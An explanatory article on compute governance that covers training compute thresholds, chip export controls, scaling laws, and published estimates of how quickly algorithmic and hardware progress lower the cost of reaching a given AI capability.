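# How Cheaper Training and the Spread of AI Capabilities Changed the Priorities of Compute Governance

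## What compute governance is and what it first aimed to do

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee or limit artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that it needs. Before anyone had worked out a theory of it, governments were already subsidising chip factories and restricting chip sales to rival countries, and in October 2023 the United States ordered AI companies to report their largest training projects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early case for the approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen researchers from the AI company OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argued that governments could use compute to see who was building powerful AI, gain some influence over which projects got resources, and help enforce rules. They did not expect it to cover every danger, and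 they wanted it confined to industrial-scale computing. They estimated that specialised AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text, images or other data for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, traditionally with far less compute.

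Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a user's question. Running a single copy takes much less hardware than training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, so anyone who obtains the weights can use a model they could never have afforded to train. Serving a whole customer base takes far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and training.

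Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an A100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 40,000 of these chips for three months. In practice it would need more chips or more time, because no chip runs at its rated speed throughout.

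To make so many chips work as one machine, developers link them with fast networks into clusters, normally inside large data centres. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI expresses a company's computing capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later, when its chips and the equipment around them drew 1.9 gigawatts.

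"Frontier" models are among the most capable in existence at a given time. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty-five times as much.

### Why compute looked governable

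An AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues singled out compute because it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

Compute is detectable because a frontier cluster fills very large buildings and uses as much electricity as a town, so hiding one would be difficult and expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how outsiders can estimate a site's computing capacity without inspecting it. Analysts search satellite images for the cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations that distinguish AI data centres from warehouses. They then count the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site produces, and use that to estimate its power use and number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. By December 2026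 the group's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. However, satellite images do not show who is renting the chips, or whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies, which could in principle cut them off. Nobody can cut off access to an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

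Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. An inspector can calculate total computing power by counting chips and multiplying by the speed listed on their data sheet. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent, and even citation counts are a poor guide to it.

Finally, the supply chain for the chips is very concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Dutch company, ASML, built all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the kind most used for AI. A government with influence over these few firms could therefore affect nearly every buyer in the world.

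Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that these facts about the industry could change. How much a regulator could do with them was also less settled than the list suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the claim that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but objects that the technical feasibility of policies based on this claim is assumed rather than demonstrated.

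An obvious alternative was to leave development alone and regulate harmful uses, as most product law does. Sastry and colleagues expected rules on use to be necessary but thought them too weak for the worst cases. Someone can run a copied or stolen model on hardware too modest for anyone to notice. Even small-scale use can do great harm, since one person who gets a workable design for a new pathogen from a model can send it to anybody. The training run happens before any such use and is much easier to notice.

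### Why the size of a training run looked like a sign of risk

Being able to see large training runs mattered because a run's size helps predict how well the resulting model will perform. The evidence for this came from scaling laws, which are relationships researchers have measured between the resources that go into a model and its performance.

Performance here has a narrow technical meaning. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its loss is a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A model with more weights can capture more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to capture. Both cost operations: doubling the weights and the data together takes about four times the compute. When researchers plotted loss against compute for a given type of model, the points fell close to a smooth curve called a power law, which in its simplest form is

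loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula implies that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If b were 0.05, to take a figure for illustration, each tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 11%. That is a slow return, but a dependable one, and a company could estimate it before spending the money. The AI researcher Rich Sutton had drawn a similar moral from the field's history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", where he argued that simple methods able to absorb more compute had repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge in by hand.

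A model's capabilities improve much less smoothly than its loss. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that scores on an arithmetic test rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are largely an artefact of marking, since a test that gives no credit for near misses hides steady improvement until the answers are exactly right. The usual reply is that getting the answer exactly right is often what matters. On either view, a model trained with much more compute than any before it may do something nobody had prepared for, which gives regulators a reason to examine it closely.

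Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk in three steps. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is tight, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, so a model trained with relatively little compute can still be highly capable in a sensitive field. Risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself, neither of which training compute measures. Scaling laws are empirical observations that could stop holding. They also mainly describe pre-training, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 more of the improvement has come from post-training and from extra compute when models are used.

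The reasons for using such a rough measure were practical. A developer can calculate the compute for a training run in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer cannot easily stay below a threshold by training less, because a smaller run with the same methods produces a weaker model. Runs that use more compute also cost more. On Heim and Koessler's assumptions about rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high enough threshold would not affect universities and small firms. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but they can be run only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended using compute only as an initial filter. They proposed that developers who cross the threshold should have to notify the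 government and test the model, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

### Rules for training runs and limits on chip sales

Discussions of compute governance often conflate two kinds of policy that grew out of this thinking or alongside it. One is the training compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a law applies to a model. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its main threshold at 10^26, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The other is a limit on who may buy chips, and the main example is the export controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022.

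A compute threshold applies to a model and its developer, and does not prohibit anything by itself. It works if the developer is within reach of the law and counts its training compute honestly, and if the size of the training run separates the models worth worrying about from the rest. A government can apply it to companies it wants to succeed.

Chip controls limit what a particular buyer can get, so a government can impose them without deciding how many operations make a model dangerous. It does have to believe that fewer or slower chips will hold the buyer back, and that the buyer cannot make up the difference through smugglers, foreign cloud services or domestic factories. The controls withhold chips whatever their purpose, including those that would run a hospital's software as well as those that would train a weapons model.

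Sastry and colleagues noted that the two approaches also require officials to measure different things. Chip controls depend on the capacity of hardware, while thresholds depend on the number of operations used to train a particular model. The two figures can support each other, since a regulator who knows the size of a cluster can tell whether its owner could cross a given threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance at the inference stage, says that existing instruments were designed for training and rest on the assumption that capability builds up during one long, expensive and geographically concentrated computation by a developer who owns or rents the machines. That describes thresholds better than chip controls, because a buyer without chips has trouble both training and running models.

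Another weakness of the threshold is that it is fixed in law while training methods keep improving. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP guards against a dangerous ability only as long as that ability takes about that much compute to produce. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for equivalent performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Suppose the first model able to help a novice make a known pathogen takes exactly 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with between about 3 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold.

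Each operation also gets cheaper as chips improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) illustrates the combined effect by comparing developers with different budgets. The developer with the largest budget reaches a given capability first. As efficiency rises, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the leader has built something substantially better. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues likewise expected the compute needed to match GPT-4 to fall from year to year while the compute needed to build the best model of the day kept rising. A fixed threshold would still cover the newest and largest models, but it would gradually stop covering developers who were catching up with older ones.

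## How the cost of reaching a given capability falls

In 2017, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. Four years later it cost about $5. The cost fell because a dollar bought more computing and researchers had found ways to get the same accuracy from fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, uses a small formal model of these two changes to work out who gains when training gets cheaper. It appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025.

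Pilz and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work on data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) considered what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. They thought that a method that gets more out of each example would also help the firm with the most examples, so it was only partly right to expect firms with enormous datasets to lose their advantage. Pilz and colleagues made the same argument about money spent on compute.

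### From dollars to performance

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on training compute. The number of operations this buys, b, depends on hardware price performance, f_h:

b = f_h(i)

How well the trained model performs, p, then depends on algorithmic efficiency, f_a:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives performance directly from spending:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

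The combined function f_c is compute efficiency. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a direct technical measure such as loss, from capability, which is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. The equations assume that the developer has enough training data and enough skilled engineers to use the compute well.

Both f_h and f_a improve over time. For any budget i, therefore,

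f_c at time t+1 > f_c at time t

This inequality is the performance effect: the same budget buys a better model than it did before.

The access effect follows from the performance effect. Suppose that i dollars were just enough to reach some level of performance last year, and that the same amount is enough for a higher level this year. If performance rises continuously with spending, some smaller sum must now be just enough for last year's level, and people who have only that much can reach it for the first time. On a graph of performance against spending, the performance effect is the curve's shift measured upward, and the access effect is the same shift measured to the left.

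For the data version, Tucker and colleagues assume that more data always improves performance and that, beyond some point, each extra example helps less than the one before. They also point out that a new method might act like a fixed amount of extra data for everyone, or it might multiply everyone's data by the same factor. A million extra examples would help a developer who had a thousand far more than one who had a billion, while doubling would help both in proportion. A statement such as "the compute needed falls threefold a year" treats progress as a multiplication, as does the worked example below.

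### Three developers and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues show how a capability spreads by imagining three kinds of developer and an unspecified "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a fixed level. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a smaller AI company, has a substantial budget but does not try to lead. The third is an individual or academic group with very little to spend. They first assume that budgets stay constant, that all developers benefit equally from each improvement in efficiency, and that developers can use only the models they trained themselves.

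At time 0, no one can afford Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can afford it at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2, and the individual at time 3, even though none of them has increased their spending.

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the paper for general readers, adds a more dangerous Capability Y. The large investor already has Y by the time the secondary actor can train a model with X. The large investor therefore stays ahead, but its lead does not stop others from acquiring X.

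The assumptions determine the order of events but not the time between them. Pilz and colleagues say that their curves are purely conceptual, so estimating dates requires actual rates of improvement.

### A worked example

Take a capability that costs $100 million to train today, and ask when it will cost $100,000, a thousandth as much. Assume that operations per dollar double every two years, which is a factor of about 1.41 a year. Assume also that better algorithms reduce the operations needed by a constant factor each year, called a here. After t years the cost is

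cost = $100 million ÷ (1.41 × a)^t

If algorithms improve threefold each year, the cost falls about 4.24-fold a year and reaches $100,000 after 4.8 years. If they improve tenfold each year, the cost falls about 14.1-fold a year and reaches $100,000 after 2.6 years.

| Cost of the same capability | Years, if algorithms improve 3× a year | Years, if algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |
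| $1 million | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| $100,000 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

These rates are illustrative assumptions. The hardware rate is close to the historical trend that Pilz and colleagues cite. An algorithmic rate of 3 is within the range of two to six in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 10 is well above it.

Most of the fall in cost comes from better algorithms. In the slower case, hardware makes training about 5 times cheaper over the 4.8 years and algorithms make it about 190 times cheaper. Better hardware alone would take about twenty years to produce the same fall. The split matters for regulation because only the algorithmic gains reduce the number of operations a training run needs. If the original run took 10^26 FLOP, the later one would take about 5 × 10^23. A rule based on the number of operations therefore reflects only the 190-fold improvement, not the full thousandfold fall in cost.

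Real costs would not fall this smoothly, because algorithmic progress tends to come as separate inventions with slower periods in between. The $100,000 covers only the compute for the final run, so a newcomer would also need to pay staff and would probably spend some money on failed attempts.

### Performance ceilings

Leaders keep a useful advantage only while better performance is worth having, and on some tasks further improvement adds little. By the early 2000s, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. A leader who spends more on that problem gains almost nothing, while cheaper training lets everyone else approach the same score. Pilz and colleagues add that the limit on useful performance can be practical as well as technical. A voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed list of commands would not work better if it could recognise rare words. In both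 cases, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues.

Large language models have no such obvious ceiling, but diminishing returns can have much the same result. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Loss follows a power law down towards a floor that no amount of compute removes, so the difference between the two developers is

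gap = A × C_small^(−α) − A × C_leader^(−α)

where C is each developer's compute after adjusting for better algorithms, and A and α are constants. They set α at 0.155. At that value, a thousand times more compute removes about two-thirds of the loss that remains above the floor. This is a large gain for a poor model and a small one for a model already near the floor. The gap therefore widens at first and then closes, even though the leader's advantage in compute never stops growing.

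The timing is much less certain than the shape. With these figures, the gap is widest a little over three years after the start, but with an exponent from older scaling research it is widest after about ten years. The evidence from real models was also mixed. Among models that cost users about the same to run, the best had moved close to the overall leaders. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

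A small difference in loss may also matter a great deal in practice. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by an overlapping group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that convergence depends on how one measures performance. They prove that if a measure has an upper limit, the gap between a developer with a fixed budget and one whose compute grows faster eventually shrinks to nothing. If the measure has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap disappears only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Going from 10^24 to 10^48 operations raises log log C by only about 0.7, so most open-ended measures that keep improving with compute will leave a lasting gap.

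The difficulty is that people can often measure the same skill either way. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a better chess program, but programs that play each other can still gain from more compute. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point with arithmetic. A small increase in a system's success rate, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the expected number of tasks it completes before its first failure from 99 to 999, and that number is what matters to a company that wants software to work unattended.

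Fogelson and colleagues argue that for some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed level, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. Better performance beyond that level adds relatively little harm, so the leading developer's stronger model offers little reassurance. Other quantities that matter for misuse have no obvious limit, including how many targets an attacker can hit and how well a model adapts to active defenders, so a lead in these may keep its value. Even where the gap between the frontier and other developers is certain to close eventually, it can widen for years first.

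### Relaxing the other assumptions

Leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Higher spending lengthens a leader's head start by letting it reach a capability sooner, but does not by itself delay anyone else. In the slower version of the worked example, the capability would have cost $1 billion about 1.6 years before it cost $100 million, so a leader prepared to spend $1 billion could have had it then. The developer with $100,000 still gets it on the same date, so the time between the two grows from 4.8 years to 6.4. The leader's extra spending could even help other developers if it pays for research that they later copy.

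Developers do not share methods equally either. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected such private methods to widen the leaders' advantage. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the importance of private methods on 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Their results only partly support the expectation. Some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others, but at the frontier the amount of compute accounted for 80–90% of performance, and private methods mattered more for making small, cheap models. The study had to rely on outside estimates of compute for many closed models and left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Efficiency also varied by a factor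 of 41 between the stronger and weaker models from the same developer, so private knowledge does not guarantee an efficient model.

Even a method that everyone knows may help some developers more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Their experiments used very small models, and the figures for larger ones are extrapolations. If the pattern holds, the proportional saving is greater at higher levels of performance, so a single annual rate of progress overstates how much a developer with a small budget gains.

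Where only relative performance counts, catching up to last year's leader may be worth very little. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a lawyer needs a stronger argument than the opposing side's. Tucker and colleagues note that in a pure winner-take-all market, an improvement available to everyone does not change who wins. Large firms can also earn more from the same improvement. A system that makes users spend 5% more time on a service is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. Firms that win early may keep customers through habit or the cost of switching, even after losing their technical lead.

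The falling cost of training sets only the latest date by which a developer with a given budget could have a capability, because people can also use models they did not train. Someone with almost no budget can pay to use a leading developer's model over the internet, download one whose weights the developer has released, or steal the weights. Any of these routes could bring the date forward by years. The developer can monitor or cut off paying users, but it cannot recall a released model.

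### Does cheaper training make leaders spend less?

This section has so far taken leaders' spending as given, but falling costs might also change it. If a company can get the same model for a tenth of the price, it could keep the savings, or spend as much as before, or more, on a better model. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

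Whether more efficient training would reduce demand for chips became a prominent question in early 2025, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. Some commentators predicted that AI companies would now need fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use, and predicted that companies would need more.

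In 2025, Epoch AI agreed that spending would probably rise but thought the Jevons paradox was a poor reason to believe it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total energy use, because the rebound is too small to cancel the saving. The result differs from market to market, and nothing in economics guarantees it for AI. The outcome for AI depends on how readily buyers replace other things with it when its price falls, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending if this elasticity is above one and a smaller share if it is below one.

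As the cost of computing collapsed, US spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become partly saturated, much as someone with a good phone has little use for a second one.

AI spending has so far risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly, so greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce spending. This does not show that efficiency caused the rise, since investors may have been responding to better products or to competition. Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect a causal link. Better algorithms raise the performance that a very large training run can achieve, which makes such runs more attractive. They also let customers buy more and better AI in place of other inputs, especially human labour.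 The effect on spending also depends on the type of improvement. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, mostly helps others catch up. DeepSeek's main changes to its model's design should also work at the largest scales, so they gave leaders a reason to train bigger models.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) defines a Jevons effect in AI as a rise in total spending on compute when the price of using AI falls. This requires the amount bought to grow by a larger proportion than the price drops. Ordinary market growth contributes to this, as do changes in how firms build their products if cheaper AI leads them to use more of it per task. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models has no natural saturation point as long as extra compute keeps improving the answers. The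 argument depends largely on that condition, and Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence of sharply diminishing returns from using more compute on a single task. A company could still use the compute to run more tasks, however.

Epoch AI's forecast depends on AI becoming much more capable than it was in 2025. If progress had stopped at that year's chatbots, cheaper algorithms would have reduced spending once everyone who wanted a chatbot had one. If AI could replace workers in every kind of job, firms might spend about as much on compute as they now pay in wages. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, while all computing hardware made up roughly 0.6% when Epoch AI wrote, so in this extreme case hardware's share could rise a hundredfold.

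## How fast training costs fall, and for whom

The worked example above assumed that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold or tenfold each year. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year. They differ partly because of statistical noise and partly because researchers define algorithmic progress differently. Some count only pre-training gains while others include post-training, and some leave out distilled models. Most also count savings from better training data, although data is not an algorithm in the usual sense.

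### Lines on a graph and controlled experiments

The most direct method tracks the training compute needed to reach a fixed score on some test. A researcher finds the first model that reached the score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. When the compute for these models is plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, the points should fall near a straight line. If the line drops by s powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s a year.

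Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, checked this method against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold per year.

Such comparisons don't show what caused the difference, because the two models differ in design, data and post-training. Ablation experiments can separate these factors. A researcher removes one innovation from a model, retrains it, and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. This requires training many models from scratch, so researchers usually use very small ones.

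### The historical baseline

Between these two methods is a third, which fits a single equation to hundreds of existing models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, judging each by how well it predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a standard scaling law in which loss depends on the number of weights, N, and the amount of training data, D:

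loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then treated progress as if each newer model had more weights and more data than it really did:

effective N = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective D = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the date in years, and g_N and g_D are rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of "effective compute".

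Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, which people usually round to a threefold fall each year. Gundlach and colleagues put the corresponding total at a 22,000-fold fall from 2012 to 2023. That total is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, the saving would be about 17-million-fold at the fast end of that range and 380-fold at the slow end. Ho and colleagues also found that, even at the central rate, growth in compute had improved performance more than algorithms had.

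The equation also uses the same algorithm quality for every developer in a given year, although developers' algorithms differ. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed how this could bias estimates of progress. If labs with better algorithms also use more data, the equation attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data, and the estimate is too low. If those labs use less data because they are already ahead, the estimate is too high. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a moderate positive correlation between algorithm quality and data use produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a moderate negative correlation produced an estimate of 93%.

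Whitfill could not establish the direction of the bias, but one comparison suggested that the original estimate of progress was too high. β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 0.04. They divided by β to calculate the rate of progress, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13%. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, still called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). With updated data, the 95% interval for the original estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

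### Newer models and higher estimates

Skill at predicting Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a chemistry problem, so later studies mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The trouble with benchmarks is that models soon get nearly everything right, and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

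C = k × log F + b

The constant k measures how much a model's capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating k required models of different sizes built to the same recipe, and only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

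Everything here depends on k. The first two Llama families, taken separately, gave values of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and nobody knows why it was so different. The full range was 1 to 50 times a year.

Scher returned to fitting straight lines, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. He fitted one line for each of a dozen score levels. The slopes ranged from a factor of about 2 a year to about 30,000, with a median of 16. Their weighted mean, calculated on the logarithms with weights he chose by judgement, was 57, which he rounded to the 60 in the title. Taking earlier research into account, he estimated an overall factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

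The median is the safer of the two figures. At the score level with the 30,000-fold slope, the line starts with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 used compute inefficiently, not because the state of the art improved tenfold in a week.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean fell only to 44 and the median did not change, so Shah dropped that objection. He still thought the estimates were too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models shift some of the work from training to use. But he agreed that threefold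 a year was too low an estimate for this kind of progress. Scher and Shah later made similar forecasts of how much less compute it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model after a year. Scher's central figure implied a 20-fold fall and Shah's about 13-fold.

Neither could do much about missing data. Leading companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so the analysis leaves out many of their models. Scher thinks OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute. If so, including it would make that line less steep. Shah expects such omissions to hide progress more often than they exaggerate it.

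Scher specified that he had measured catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers cut the compute needed for something a model can already do. Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, to isolate the effect of compute in a single training run. Scher kept them because developers use existing models to build new ones. Scher's choice is more useful for studying how a fixed capability spreads, provided the followers have access to a stronger model to learn from.

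### The falling price of using a model

Most people never train a model, so the cost that matters to them is the cost of running one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used archived web price lists from April 2024 to October 2025 to calculate what it would have cost to run each model through a benchmark. Among the cheapest models at each level of performance, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

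Epoch AI had earlier estimated much faster falls, by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year at three levels of capability. Those estimates were for the price per token, the short piece of text by which providers charge. Reasoning models write far more tokens before they answer, so they can be expensive to use even when the price per token is low. For this reason, the smaller Qwen model above costs more to use than its predecessor, though it took a tenth as much compute to train.

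Prices also fall because chips improve and because competition squeezes profits. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of running them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline, which they attributed to better algorithms, was about a factor of 3 a year on average. The rate of decline differed greatly by level of performance. Before these adjustments, the price of the best performance on a set of hard science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the weakest fell by a factor of only 1.7.

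| Study | What it measures | Models from | Central estimate (times a year) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given skill at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability, without distilled models | Up to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Training compute to catch up with a given score | 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
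| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of running open models for a given score, after removing hardware gains | 2024–2025 | 3 | Not comparable |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical forum post, argues that the two 3s in the table have little to do with each other, since one concerns training and the other use, so neither confirms the other. On this view, running costs fall mainly because companies keep distilling better frontier models into small, cheap ones. That would benefit customers but would not make it any easier to train a frontier model from scratch.

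### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues, whose comparison of the transformer with the older LSTM appears in the previous section, looked for innovations that could explain the 22,000-fold saving. They took a small transformer and undid its refinements one at a time, including the way it tracks word order and the rule for adjusting its weights. Most of these had saved less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

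Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76, still some 290 times short.

Their explanation is that the largest savings depend on how much compute a developer uses. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the part of each one's loss that scaling can remove. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much extra compute the LSTM needs to keep up:

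LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at roughly 77 times for the training budgets of 2017. For those of 2023, which they took to be about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a typical notable model, they estimated 352 times for the switch to an early transformer alone.

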